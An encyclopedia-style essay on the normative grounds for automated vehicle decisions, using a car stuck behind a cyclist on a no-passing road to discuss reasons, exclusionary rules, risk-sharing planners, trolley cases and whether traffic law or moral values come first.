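# Normative Grounds for the Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles

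## What a normative reason is and how it applies to a driving decision

An autonomous vehicle, usually called an "automated vehicle" in law, is one whose software does the driving for at least part of a trip. On an ordinary street the software has to brake, yield, wait and overtake, and people can ask whether each of these acts was justified. Early work on the ethics of such vehicles focused on the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about unavoidable deaths, and applied it to whom a car should hit when it must hit someone. More recent work covers everyday traffic, where the stakes are lower but safety, law, courtesy and travel time still conflict. In philosophy, a normative reason is a fact that counts for or against an act, and its ground is whatever makes it count. Possible grounds for a driving decision include moral values, traffic law and the expectations of other people on the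 road.

### The car behind the cyclist

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, put the following case to 18 experts. A passenger is riding to the office in an automated vehicle for an important meeting. At the car's present speed, the trip will take 20 minutes and the passenger will be on time. The car comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid vehicles in both directions to cross them, for safety reasons. No safe passing zone is in sight, but the opposite lane is empty for the moment. The car can stay behind the cyclist or cross the lines to pass her.

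In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) trace the scene to a real drive in which a Tesla running Full Self-Driving Beta software stayed behind a cyclist on a no-passing road, while a human driver overtook illegally. For their simulation, they slowed the cyclist to 5 km/h on a road with a 30 km/h limit.

Details such as the cyclist's speed change how much the delay matters. If she rides at half the car's speed, the passenger loses one minute for every two spent behind her. If she rides at 5 km/h and the car could do 30, the passenger loses five minutes for every six. The passenger is losing time in both cases, but the first delay is a mild nuisance and the second means a missed meeting.

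### Reasons that favour an act and reasons that move someone to it

A normative reason is "a consideration that counts in favour of" acting in a certain way. The phrase is T. M. Scanlon's, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) takes it as its starting point. There are also normative reasons against acting. Most philosophers hold that these reasons are facts, because only what is actually the case can favour anything. If a van is coming down the opposite lane, that the lane is empty cannot be a reason to move into it, however sure the passenger is that it is empty. A fact can also be a reason when nobody has noticed it. A pothole that will make the cyclist swerve in three seconds is a reason to leave her more room, even if neither the passenger nor the car's cameras have detected it.

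A motivating reason is what an agent takes to favour an action and acts on. Suppose the passenger grows impatient, takes the wheel and overtakes. Donald Davidson, in an influential 1963 paper, would have described the reason as a desire to be on time and a belief that passing the cyclist will achieve it, which together cause the act. This is now a minority view. One objection is that the passenger, when deciding, thinks about the meeting and the empty lane, and hardly ever about having a belief about the lane. Another, from Jonathan Dancy, is that people must sometimes be able to act for a good reason, which seems impossible if good reasons are facts and motivating reasons are states of mind. Many philosophers therefore now identify the motivating reason with the thing believed, whether true or false. Both sides accept that a person can be moved by something that does not in fact favour the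 act, and this matters more for traffic than their disagreement.

A person can mistake something for a normative reason in two ways. The first is to be wrong about the facts. Suppose a passenger wants to overtake because they think they are late for a meeting, but they have not read a colleague's message moving it to the afternoon. There is no urgency, and so no normative reason of that kind to overtake. The second is to have the facts right but be wrong about what they favour. A driver can see that a cyclist is one metre from the bumper and take this as a reason to press closer, so that the cyclist will pull over, when it is a reason not to. Engineers have to correct the two mistakes differently. Better sensors help with errors of fact, but a car that measured the gap to the centimetre could still treat it as a reason to move closer.

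Errors that nobody could have avoided are harder to assess. The encyclopedia entry discusses a case from Judith Thomson in which flipping a light switch at home will, through a freak coincidence, burn the neighbour. All the facts together seem to count against flipping it, yet it is odd to tell the householder not to. A driver faces a similar case when a motorcycle hidden in a dip is approaching fast in a lane that looks empty. Perspectivists hold that only facts within an agent's reach bear on what the agent ought to do. Other philosophers distinguish two senses of "ought", one relative to all the facts and one relative to what the agent knows or believes.

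Both senses are useful for vehicles. An investigator who wants to prevent the next crash needs all the facts, whereas a judgement of fault depends more on what the system could have detected. The case of a vehicle is more complicated than that of Thomson's householder because a manufacturer chooses the car's sensors, while human drivers do not choose how far they can see. The car may be unable to detect a fact only because somebody left out a radar unit to save money. In that case, the car's limited perspective may excuse the manoeuvre without excusing the people who built the car.

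### The reason and its ground

The fact that a cyclist is one metre from a vehicle is a reason for the vehicle to slow down. This fact only describes positions on a road, and the same distance to a drifting plastic bag would hardly matter. The distance to the cyclist matters because the cyclist's safety has value, and that value is the ground of the reason.

An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* uses etiquette to illustrate how reasons depend on norms. In some countries the right thing to do on first meeting someone is to shake hands, and in others it is to kiss them on both cheeks. Similarly, an oncoming car on a narrow road favours steering left in Britain and right in the Netherlands, because the two countries have different rules about which side to keep to. Double yellow lines, too, have a meaning only because a traffic code gives them one.

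A fact can count as a reason on more than one ground. The metre between a car and a cyclist may count because the cyclist's safety matters, because a traffic code sets a minimum distance, or because cyclists steer on the expectation that drivers will hold back. All three may be true at once. So people can agree that the car should slow down but disagree about why, and their disagreement shows only when the grounds support different decisions.

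Philosophers also disagree about grounds more generally. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz holds that reasons are facts that make an action good in some respect and to some degree. Desire-based accounts, which go back to David Hume, tie a person's reasons to what that person wants or would want after sound reflection. Scanlon and others think no informative analysis is possible and treat "counting in favour" as basic. The desire-based view accounts well for the passenger's hurry, since the delay matters only because the passenger wants to arrive. It has more trouble accounting for the cyclist's danger, which seems to be a reason for the passenger to leave the wheel alone whether or not the passenger cares about her.

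As the term is used here, a reason is a fact, so values, goals and norms are not themselves reasons. A value such as safety favours a particular manoeuvre only when a fact connects it to the scene. It favours braking when a cyclist is a metre ahead, but favours little on an empty road. Likewise, the rule against crossing the lines bears on the car only because this road has such lines. The problem with goals and intentions is different. Intending to overtake does not in itself give a person a reason to overtake, because otherwise forming any foolish plan would justify it. But a fact about a goal can be a reason. The fact that the passenger wants to be at the office by nine gives some support to a quicker route.

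Many engineering papers use "reason" for all of these. In the abstract of their interview study, Suryana and colleagues define human reasons as "the values, intentions, and expectations that justify actions", but in the method section they define reasons as normative reasons or factual considerations, as opposed to motivational ones. The journal version, *Reasons and principles for automated vehicle decisions in ethically ambiguous everyday scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2026), keeps both definitions and, in a ranking task, uses people's intentions as stand-ins for their reasons.

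This loose use of "reason" often does no harm. In the simulation study, Suryana and colleagues give a policymaker the "reason" of regulatory compliance, which is a ground, but they compute its score from the car's sideways position on the road, which is a fact. The cyclist's score likewise depends on how near the car is and how long it has followed her. The looseness causes trouble when a person's intention doesn't match the facts. A car built to follow the passenger's intention would overtake for the sake of the meeting that had moved to the afternoon, while a car built to respond to the facts behind that intention would not, provided it had access to the passenger's calendar.

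### Outweighing and excluding

Most reasons are pro tanto, meaning each has some weight but other reasons can outweigh it. In the cyclist case, the passenger's delay is a pro tanto reason to pass, as is the cyclist's discomfort if she dislikes having a car behind her. The hidden stretch of road ahead and the risk of startling her are reasons to stay back. On the simplest account, one adds up the weights on each side and does what the heavier side supports. If neither side outweighs the other, the car may pass, but it isn't true that it ought to.

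Comparing reasons to weights on a scale has known limits. Reasons cannot always be added together, because two of them, such as a delay and the passenger's irritation at it, may be one consideration counted twice. A reason's weight can change with context, and some pairs of reasons may have no common measure. It is also not obvious that one must always choose the option with the strongest support when an alternative is good enough.

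Raz thought that the picture also leaves out exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. Adams's *In defense of exclusionary reasons* retells two of his examples. In the first, Colin promises his wife to decide about their son's schooling only on the basis of the son's interests. School fees are a legitimate consideration, but the promise excludes them. If the son's interests favour a private school, Colin ought to choose one, even if the balance of all reasons favours a public one. In the second, a judge must impose a minimum sentence although the details of the case call for leniency. The rule excludes leniency from the decision rather than outweighing it, and the judge may still reasonably regret the outcome. Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, counts the idea among Raz's signature contributions and notes that Raz thought such reasons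 were also common outside the law.

The rule against crossing the yellow lines could either outweigh the passenger's hurry or exclude it. If the rule merely outweighs hurry, being five minutes late would not justify crossing, but missing a flight might. If the rule excludes hurry, lateness is not the kind of consideration that can justify crossing, however late the passenger is, though the lateness may still be regrettable. The rule need not exclude every other consideration, and one that excludes convenience may still allow the car to swerve across the lines when the cyclist falls in front of it.

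Adams distinguishes exclusion, which depends on the kind of choice the agent is making, from undercutting, another kind of defeat, in which a feature of the situation stops a fact from counting as a reason. The empty lane seems to favour overtaking, but if it is empty because roadworks have closed it fifty metres further on, its emptiness no longer favours anything.

Critics have attacked exclusionary reasons since Raz proposed them. Some think they are just ordinary reasons of great weight, which would mean that the yellow lines differ from a patch of ice only in degree. Another objection is that Raz's exclusionary reasons require an agent not to be *motivated* by certain considerations, but people cannot simply choose what moves them. Adams finds this objection decisive against Raz's version and proposes instead that an excluded reason stops counting towards the justification of the kind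 of choice the exclusion covers, whatever the agent's motives. Whether or not this settles the philosophical dispute, it makes the notion easier to apply to a machine, because an engineer can leave travel time out of the calculation whenever a path would cross the lines without deciding whether a car has motives.

### Where a reason can enter the software

Driving software usually repeats the same steps many times a second. It turns data from cameras and other sensors into a list of objects with positions and speeds (perception), and estimates where each object will be in the next few seconds (prediction). A planner then generates candidate trajectories, which are possible paths and speeds for the vehicle over those seconds. The software scores the trajectories and picks the best, and a controller converts it into steering, throttle and braking.

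Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, argues that every component must respond to human reasons, from perception and prediction to evaluation and control, not just the scoring step. In the cyclist case, for example, if the perception software cannot register that she is looking over her shoulder, later components cannot take that into account. Developers can also build a norm into prediction without intending to. Suryana tentatively suggests that an apparent assumption that nobody crosses where there is no legal crossing may have contributed to an incident in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian several metres. If so, the software used a rule about where people should cross to predict where they would cross.

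The generating and scoring steps correspond roughly to different ways of treating the yellow lines. A designer can penalize crossing them at the scoring step, so that a large enough gain elsewhere outweighs the penalty, or prevent the planner from generating any path that crosses them. Such a ban is cruder than exclusion in Raz's sense because it removes the option itself, not just certain reasons for taking it, so the car could not cross even to avoid a fallen cyclist. It would be closer to Raz's idea to keep the crossing path among the candidates but ignore travel time when scoring it.

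A reason can also affect the decision from outside the loop. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) adds a supervising layer that monitors how well the car's behaviour fits the reasons of the people affected. When the fit gets too poor, the layer makes the planner look for a new trajectory. In a simulation of the cyclist scene, the car follows the cyclist for 11 seconds before the layer triggers this search.

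Some systems have few or no explicit rules and learn to drive from recordings of human drivers. Suryana objects that imitation reproduces what people do, including their errors, without the reasons that make the behaviour reasonable. A network trained on many drivers who cross double lines to pass cyclists may well learn to do the same, and its training may not distinguish drivers who checked that the road was clear from those who were merely impatient. Reasons can still influence such a system through the choice of recordings, the training objective, or a separate check on the trajectories that the network proposes. The separate check has the advantage that someone can inspect it, but it can only reject bad trajectories and cannot supply a good one that the network never proposed.

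How much depends on the software varies with the level of automation. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At level 2, driver assistance, a person must watch the road constantly; at level 3, the person may look away but must take over on request. Vehicles at levels 4 and 5 can run without direct human supervision, though level 4 vehicles can do so only in certain areas or conditions. A human driver can act on a reason that the software misses, but this safeguard is limited because, as one expert told Suryana and colleagues, drivers often become inattentive when automation does most of the driving. In a driverless car, the designers must provide for the relevant reasons before the trip begins, or at least give people a way to convey them during it.

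People disagree about why the metre between the car and the cyclist counts, and about how much authority the yellow lines have. Those who put moral values first hold that the cyclist's life and safety matter in their own right, and that traffic rules give reasons only so far as they serve such values. Those who put traffic law first reply that the lines settle the matter, because a public authority has drawn them for everyone and neither a passenger nor a manufacturer is entitled to change them. Others base reasons on what people on the road expect of one another, so that the car should keep to its side because the cyclist and any oncoming driver are relying on it to do so. The view based on meaningful human control requires the car to respond to the reasons of each person concerned, here the passenger, the cyclist and the lawmaker.

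## The view that moral values come first

According to the view that moral values come first, laws and customs give an autonomous vehicle reasons to act only because following them serves life, fairness and freedom of movement. For example, a car has reason to stay on its side of double yellow lines because they are painted where drivers cannot see far enough ahead to overtake safely, and staying there protects people. The same kind of reason applies to customs such as letting a waiting driver pull out. Where law and custom fail to serve these values, or do not cover the case, the values bear on the decision directly.

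People already use values to explain and correct traffic rules. Suppose an authority straightens a blind bend but leaves the old lines in place. A resident who asks for their removal will point out that drivers can now see 300 metres ahead. A defender of traffic law can accept this as an argument for changing the rule. Those who put values first go further and hold that the lines have lost most of their force even before anyone repaints the road. Their remaining force comes from other values, such as the safety of an oncoming driver who still relies on the lines.

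Traffic law also does not settle many driving decisions. If the lane is wide enough, a car can squeeze past the cyclist without breaking the rule against crossing the yellow lines, but this puts her in more danger than if the car moved into an empty lane and gave her two metres. Some traffic codes set a minimum passing distance, but none sets a speed for passing a parked van that may hide a child.

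The case for putting values first is strongest where law or custom is itself unfair. Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, cites studies in which drivers discriminated by age, race and income when yielding to pedestrians. A car that learned from these drivers would discriminate in the same way. Himmelreich also notes that American liability law ties damages to the income that a victim's dependants lose, so a manufacturer could limit its costs by programming cars to drive more carefully in rich areas than in poor ones. Explaining what is wrong with these cars requires a standard of fairness that does not come from the custom or the liability rule.

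### Everyday driving as a distribution of risk

*Autonomous Driving Ethics* (Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues, 2021) discusses an example from *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan) in which a car drives between a cyclist and a lorry. Moving towards the cyclist puts her at more risk, because a collision would injure her far more than the passengers. Moving towards the lorry puts the passengers at more risk, because the lorry is much heavier than the car. Even if the car never hits anyone, its position in the lane determines how the risk is shared among the people involved.

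Manufacturers have an incentive to favour the people who buy their cars. Geisslinger and colleagues mention a 2014 Google patent on positioning a car in its lane to minimize its own exposure to risk. Nyholm (2023) recalls in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* that a Mercedes representative told an interviewer in 2016 that the company's cars would always prioritize their owners. Buyers may be less selfish than this suggests, since participants in an experiment by Krügel were willing to accept some risk to benefit other road users. The European Union also set a precedent for regulation when it banned bull bars, the metal frames on the front of some cars, after studies found that they endangered pedestrians and cyclists. Software is harder to police than bull bars because an inspector can't tell by looking at a car that it is programmed to drive a few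 centimetres further from lorries.

Human drivers make the same choices, mostly without thinking. Himmelreich gives two reasons why automation makes these choices a moral problem. First, engineers have to specify what "slow down a bit" means for every combination of visibility, traffic and neighbourhood. Second, each setting applies to every car that runs the software. In a hypothetical example, a programmer lets cars pass cyclists ten centimetres closer, which adds one chance in ten million of a serious collision to each pass. No single driver would notice the difference, but over a billion passes the change would injure about a hundred cyclists.

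Safety also competes with other values. Braking hard before every crossing with poor visibility protects pedestrians but slows everyone down, and how a whole fleet brakes and accelerates affects noise and emissions. In the cyclist case, her safety conflicts with the passenger's freedom of movement. Appealing to values therefore does not by itself determine what the car should do.

### Whether crash dilemmas help

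Many early writers tried to settle such conflicts with trolley cases. In the original thought experiment, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Philosophers disagree about whether these cases help anyone program a car.

Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, describe a lorry that veers into the path of a car with five passengers. The car can save them only by swerving onto the pavement, where an elderly man is walking. Unlike a trolley case, this one involves uncertainty about what the lorry weighs, whether its driver will brake in the last half-second, and whether the man will jump clear. Many people who would refuse to kill him for certain might accept a 1% chance of his death to save five others, and trolley cases do not show at what probability they would change their answer.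 Nyholm and Smids add that the person at the switch in a trolley case decides alone and on the spot, whereas engineers, lawmakers and citizens settle a car's programming in advance, can consider anything relevant, and must also decide who will be responsible for a crash.

Himmelreich doubts that trolley cases can arise at all. In such a case, the car cannot avoid a collision but can still choose how to crash. At low speed the car can choose, but its passenger would probably survive hitting a wall, so the harm to the passenger is not comparable to the harm to the person the car would otherwise hit. At a speed high enough to kill the passenger, the car probably has too little control to choose. Himmelreich presents this as a worry rather than a proof, because it depends on facts about engineering.

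Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, replies that a case can be informative even if it never occurs. No real gas is ideal, yet the ideal gas law helps to explain how the pressure of real gases depends on temperature. Similarly, an artificial case can isolate one morally relevant feature of an act. Keeling imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd of pedestrians. A nearby car can either brake, in which case the motorcyclist will hit and kill the pedestrians, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing one person and saving the crowd. If avoiding harm were all that mattered, the car would have to ram the motorcyclist. Since it seems permissible to brake, something else must matter too, perhaps the difference between doing harm and allowing it.

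Keeling answers the objection about risk with standard decision theory. An agent who does not know which of several possible worlds is the actual one should choose the act with the highest expected value:

expected value = Σ (credence in world i) × (moral value of the outcome in world i)

Risk affects the car's credences, or degrees of belief. Trolley cases help to settle the moral values, which a programmer needs whether or not the outcome is certain.

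This is a good answer if the badness of a risk is the badness of the outcome multiplied by its probability. Nyholm and Smids point out that imposing a risk on someone might be wrong even if no harm follows. Keeling could count imposing the risk as part of the outcome, since the theory defines outcomes broadly enough to include facts about what the agent did. But we cannot learn how bad that part is from a case in which every outcome is certain. Trolley cases can therefore help to identify what matters, but they help much less in deciding how large a risk is acceptable.

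The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Keeling agrees that nobody should build algorithms that take trolley cases as inputs and return permitted acts, because a real car would not have the information such algorithms need. Nyholm now holds that comparing trolley cases with real traffic is always useful, at least indirectly, because working out the differences shows what matters on real roads. One difference is that the people on the tracks are equally innocent. In Nyholm's account, the philosophers Frances Kamm and Antti Kauppinen argue that someone whose recklessness created a danger may have to bear more of it. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, also gives responsibility a large role. Lawlor argues that even someone who would divert the trolley should conclude that a car must not swerve to avoid a person in its path if swerving puts others at risk.

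### Calculating a person's risk

If the moral question in ordinary traffic is who should bear how much risk, a planner needs principles for sharing risk and a way to measure it. Geisslinger and colleagues proposed both in 2021. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp turned the proposal into working software in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2023.

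For each trajectory u, the planner multiplies the probability p that a road user will be in a collision by the harm H that the collision would do to that person:

R(u) = p(u) × H(u)

The probability reflects uncertainty about where other people will go. A neural network predicts the cyclist's most likely path and a spread around it, and the planner uses these to calculate how likely she and the car are to collide. Harm runs from 0 for no injury to 1 for the worst possible. Geisslinger and colleagues estimate it from American crash records as the probability of a serious injury, with separate equations for people inside vehicles and for vulnerable road users. They leave out property damage and personal characteristics such as age and gender, and they decline to rank death against a lifelong disability.

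Harm depends largely on how abruptly a collision changes a person's speed. If road users A and B have masses m and speeds v and collide at an angle α, the change for A is:

Δv(A) = m(B) / (m(A) + m(B)) × √(v(A)² + v(B)² − 2 · v(A) · v(B) · cos α)

Suppose the cyclist and her bicycle weigh 90 kg and the car weighs 1,500 kg. If the car hits her from behind at 30 km/h while she rides at 5 km/h, her speed changes by about 24 km/h and the car's by about 1.4 km/h. Anyone who distributes risk between the two has to start from this imbalance.

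The car's chances of hitting the cyclist at different moments along the trajectory are not independent, so Geisslinger and colleagues use the highest value at any moment as her risk for the whole trajectory.

### Five principles for sharing risk

The principle of lowest total risk, which Geisslinger and colleagues call the Bayes principle, favours the trajectory with the smallest average risk A across all n road users:

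A = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n

It counts everyone, but it lets the car put a large risk on one person whenever the others together gain slightly more. Equal treatment corrects for this by adding a cost D for the differences between people's risks:

D = Σ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (number of pairs of road users)

Equal treatment has absurd results when it is the only principle, as Geisslinger and colleagues showed in the 2021 paper. Their example is a car that must choose between two trajectories. On the first, two people will certainly die. On the second, one of them has a 1% chance of a very slight injury and the other is safe. A car programmed only for equality would take the first trajectory and kill both people, because their risks are then equal.

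Protection of the worst-off, or the maximin principle, goes back to the political philosopher John Rawls. In the planner it minimizes the gravest possible injury:

M = (largest Hᵢ)^γ, where γ is at least 1

This term contains no probability. Since harm lies between 0 and 1, a larger γ makes the term smaller, which partly compensates for the usually low probability of the most serious injury. The principle also has an absurd result, because a car that followed only this principle would inflict a harm of 0.99 with certainty on any number of people to spare one person a 1% chance of the worst possible harm.

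The fourth principle, responsibility, gives less weight to the risk of people who created the danger. Each person has a responsibility value r, from 0 to just under 1, and the term S is the sum of r × R over all road users. The full cost of a trajectory's risk is then:

cost = w(A) × A + w(D) × D + w(M) × M − w(A) × S

Somebody has to choose the weights w. Geisslinger and colleagues subtract S with the same weight as A to prevent the planner from lowering its cost by raising a reckless person's risk for no benefit. But A is an average and S is a plain sum. In a scene with five people, raising the risk to anyone whose r exceeds one fifth would therefore lower the combined cost of A and S. Dividing S by the number of road users, as in A, would remove the problem.

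A person can become responsible for a risk by breaking a traffic rule, by bringing a heavy motor vehicle onto the road, or by having more room to avoid the collision, as the driver behind usually has in a rear-end crash. The cyclist in her own lane has broken no rule and her bicycle is light, so her risk counts in full. The calculation therefore uses traffic law as evidence of who created a risk, as a view based on values would.

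The last principle, a maximum acceptable risk, applies before any weighing. The planner may choose a trajectory above this ceiling only if there is none below it. Geisslinger and colleagues give an example close to the cyclist case, in which a car stays behind a group of cyclists because overtaking them would exceed the ceiling. It would stay there whatever the road markings were. Among trajectories below the ceiling, the planner weighs lost time and discomfort along with risk. If every trajectory exceeds the ceiling, it considers only risk. The ceiling cannot be zero, because a car that accepted no risk would never move. Geisslinger and colleagues argue that states already set such ceilings implicitly, through speed limits and minimum distances.

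### An invented example

Suppose the car can choose between two trajectories. X passes close to the cyclist, and Y gives her more room but brings the car nearer to a wall.

| Trajectory | Cyclist's risk | Passenger's risk | Total | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Y | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

A car takes X if it minimizes total risk, and Y if it treats people equally or protects whoever bears the most risk. The planner's own version of protecting the worst-off is based on possible injuries instead of risks, so it would not distinguish X from Y if the gravest possible injury were the same on both.

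Without that term, X scores 2.5 × w(A) + 3 × w(D), while Y scores 3 × w(A). X has the lower score only if total risk has more than six times the weight of equality. If the cyclist is riding without lights at dusk and the programmers set her responsibility at 0.5, a factor of four is enough, provided that they average S over the two people. A ceiling of 3.5 units on any one person's risk would rule out X whatever the weights. None of these numbers follows from the formula. Someone who thinks that the cyclist should not have to carry four units of risk for the passenger's sake, and someone who thinks that a total of five units is better than six, could use the same software with different settings.

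### Simulation results and later work

Geisslinger and colleagues gave the principles equal weight in their ethical planner and ran it in 2,000 simulated scenarios. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimized only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. Because most risks were close to zero, they examined the hundred highest for each group. Taking risk into account made everyone safer than under the standard planner. The car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but other road users, especially vulnerable ones, faced significantly less risk under the ethical planner. Vulnerable road users' risk fell by more than the car occupants' risk rose, but vulnerable road users still faced more risk because collisions injure them more severely.

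The simulated accidents are weaker evidence. Total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and the selfish planner, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The other road users also followed fixed paths regardless of what the car did, whereas a real cyclist may wobble or pull over when a car comes close. The simulation therefore could not test the responsibility principle. TUM (2023), the university in Munich where the group works, announced that road tests with a research vehicle called EDGAR would follow.

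The planner also accounts for only some of the danger to other people. In the 2021 framework, the car counts the cyclist's risk of colliding with the car but cannot quantify her risk of colliding with anyone else. Such a planner would not ram Keeling's motorcyclist, but only because it leaves out the danger to the crowd. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) raises a related objection, that existing planners ignore road users' different perspectives on risk, and proposes one that can switch between minimizing risk from the car's perspective and from that of each other road user. This could matter a great deal to the cyclist, since a van approaching from a side road may threaten her and not the car.

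*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards and penalties. It argues that focusing on extreme cases hides everyday choices, such as following distance, which together determine how safe and fair traffic is. It also describes an alternative to weighted sums, in which a planner ranks road users by priority and reduces the risk to the highest-ranked first. In the invented example, a planner that ranks cyclists highest would choose Y, even if Y put 30 units on the passenger.

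### What two expert bodies took from these values

In 2017, a German ethics commission published twenty guidelines for automated and connected driving. The first, which Bonnefon and colleagues quote, states that the primary purpose of automated transport is to improve safety for all road users. Under the second, licensing such systems is justifiable only if they promise to reduce harm, and Geisslinger and colleagues read this as a comparison with human drivers. The commission also ruled out age as a basis for decisions and distinguished people who help create traffic risks from those who do not.

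Following Kant's idea that nobody may be used merely as a means, the commission forbids sacrificing innocent people to save other potential victims. But it permits programming that reduces the expected number of victims, provided that their identities are not yet settled. This is easy to apply before a trip, when nobody knows which cyclists the fleet will meet and a setting that lowers total risk may benefit them all. It is less clear what the rule implies once the car is on the road and the planner is comparing trajectories for a particular cyclist and passenger. If it chooses a trajectory that raises the cyclist's risk to lower the passenger's, one can defend the choice as the application of a policy made when everyone was anonymous, but the cyclist who bears the added risk can now be identified.

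An expert group of the European Commission made twenty recommendations in 2020. According to Geisslinger and colleagues, the group treats crash dilemmas as a limiting case of risk management and calls for shared ethical principles to govern it. The group holds that no single principle for distributing risk is enough, wants vulnerable road users to be protected about as well as others, and hopes to create a "culture of responsibility". These demands support a combination of principles like the one in the Munich planner, but do not specify how much weight each principle should have.

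### Disagreement about values

The main objection to putting moral values first is that reasonable people disagree about them. On today's roads, drivers with different values drive differently, and no single view prevails. A manufacturer that sets the weights given to these values in a million cars imposes one answer on passengers, cyclists and pedestrians, most of whom never agreed to it. Himmelreich argues that this makes the problem political rather than moral. Moral philosophy is about how an individual should act, whereas political philosophy is about how people who disagree about that can live under shared arrangements. In an article for general readers, Himmelreich adds that a city or a society has to agree on the answers because the questions concern everyone in it.

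One reply is to let each owner choose. Geisslinger and colleagues discuss a proposal by Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor for an "ethical knob" that runs from altruist to egoist, with a higher insurance premium at the egoist end. An elderly couple might choose to sacrifice themselves in a crash, while a father might refuse to let his car sacrifice him. But the knob reflects the values of only some of the people affected. A cyclist cannot control the settings of the car behind her, and the owner's higher premium does not make her safer. Gogoll and Müller argue for a mandatory setting because they think it would be in the interest of society as a whole. Nyholm and Smids warn that different settings in different cars would make coordination harder and roads less safe.

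A more promising reply is public reason, which Rawls developed in *Political Liberalism* (1993). Rawls argues that because citizens will always differ about religion and the good life, they should justify their answers to basic political questions in terms that others can accept as free and equal citizens. A car manufacturer could not, on this view, defend giving cyclists less room by claiming that its customers are worth more or that cycling is a foolish way to live. Appeals to bodily safety, equal treatment and the freedom to travel can be justified in this way, because people need these things whatever else they believe. Disagreement about values at this level is therefore narrower than the objection assumes.

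Public reason does not settle whether to put less risk on people overall or to avoid making one person carry the burden, because any citizen can recognize both considerations. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights and the risk ceiling to a future social consensus. If no consensus emerges, somebody will need to hold a vote or delegate the decision.

Keeling argues that votes or preferences should not settle everything. Broad acceptance may be necessary for a good answer, but it is not sufficient. If most voters drive and few cycle, a majority might favour trajectories that put nearly all the risk on cyclists, and there would still be a moral reason against programming cars that way. Keeling also points out that the law already draws on moral arguments without losing public support, as in prohibiting theft and murder. These arguments defend the moral view against unjust majorities, but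 the prohibition of murder is a much easier case than a six-to-one ratio between total risk and equality.

For questions of that second kind, the defender of values has to allow a fair public decision some authority of its own. Suppose a parliament fixes the ratio at six, and an engineer sincerely believes that three would be fairer. If each engineer may follow their own judgement of the values, the cyclist is again subject to whatever the manufacturer believes. The engineer therefore has a reason to use six even if six is not the best number. Those who put values first can trace this reason to fairness, which requires people to accept a share in common decisions instead of overruling them. But they then have to admit that a rule can bind the car even where the values alone would support a different one.

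## The view that traffic law comes first

On the view that traffic law comes first, an autonomous vehicle must follow the rules set by a legitimate authority, and neither the manufacturer nor the passenger may override them with a private judgement about safety or fairness. Parliaments and road authorities should weigh such values when they make the rules, and courts should do so when they interpret them. An engineer who thinks the double yellow lines on some road are pointless can ask the authority to remove them, but until it does, the car must stay behind a cyclist if passing would mean crossing the lines.

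This arrangement suits people who disagree about values. Anyone can look up a traffic rule, whereas the weights in a planner's cost function are in software that the cyclist will never see. Elected bodies, or officials who answer to them, make the rules, and people who dislike a rule know where to complain. The rules bind every make of car equally. Compliance is also fairly easy to test. An inspector with a camera can show that a wheel crossed the line, but cannot easily show that a manufacturer gave the cyclist's safety too little weight.

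D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, add an argument from public policy. A city that lowers a speed limit cannot count on human drivers to slow down, but a fleet that obeys the traffic code would adapt whenever the code changed. Legislators could then make roads safer more effectively, and the software would remain under some human oversight. Chris Gerdes, a Stanford engineer who co-wrote the paper, likewise says in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) that people want these systems to be accountable to them, and that obedience to traffic law is the mechanism they have for this.

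Prakken (2017), in *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, goes further and holds that law and ethics almost completely coincide on the road, since both serve safe and efficient traffic. Where they seem to conflict, the law often provides an exception. In the Netherlands, for example, a driver may pass a red light if doing so is safe and is necessary to get a wounded person to hospital. But fairness matters too. Himmelreich's example of cars that drive more carefully in rich areas describes behavior that could be safe, efficient and legal but still unfair.

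### How a rule can give a reason

The advantages of having traffic law do not explain why a line of paint gives a particular car a reason to stay back on an empty road. *Reason-Giving and the Law* (Enoch, 2011) points out that every set of rules produces reasons of its own kind. Chess gives a player a chess reason not to move the king into check, and a code of honour may give a man an honour reason to fight a duel, though he has no genuine reason to do so. In the same way, the line gives the car a legal reason to stay back, but this does not settle whether the car has a genuine one. Some laws are so stupid or corrupt that they give nobody a genuine reason to obey.

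One explanation is that rules solve coordination problems. Gur (2019), in *Legal Facts and Reasons for Action*, gives the example of the rule to drive on the left. A rule to drive on the right would do just as well, but once the law specifies a side, drivers expect one another to keep to it, and each has a reason to do the same. Double yellow lines also help drivers coordinate, because a driver coming round a bend relies on finding the lane clear. But they are less arbitrary than the choice between left and right, because they mark places with poor visibility. Coordination also does little to explain why a driver should obey the lines when nobody is coming. If most local drivers cross them to pass cyclists, coordination might even be a reason to cross.

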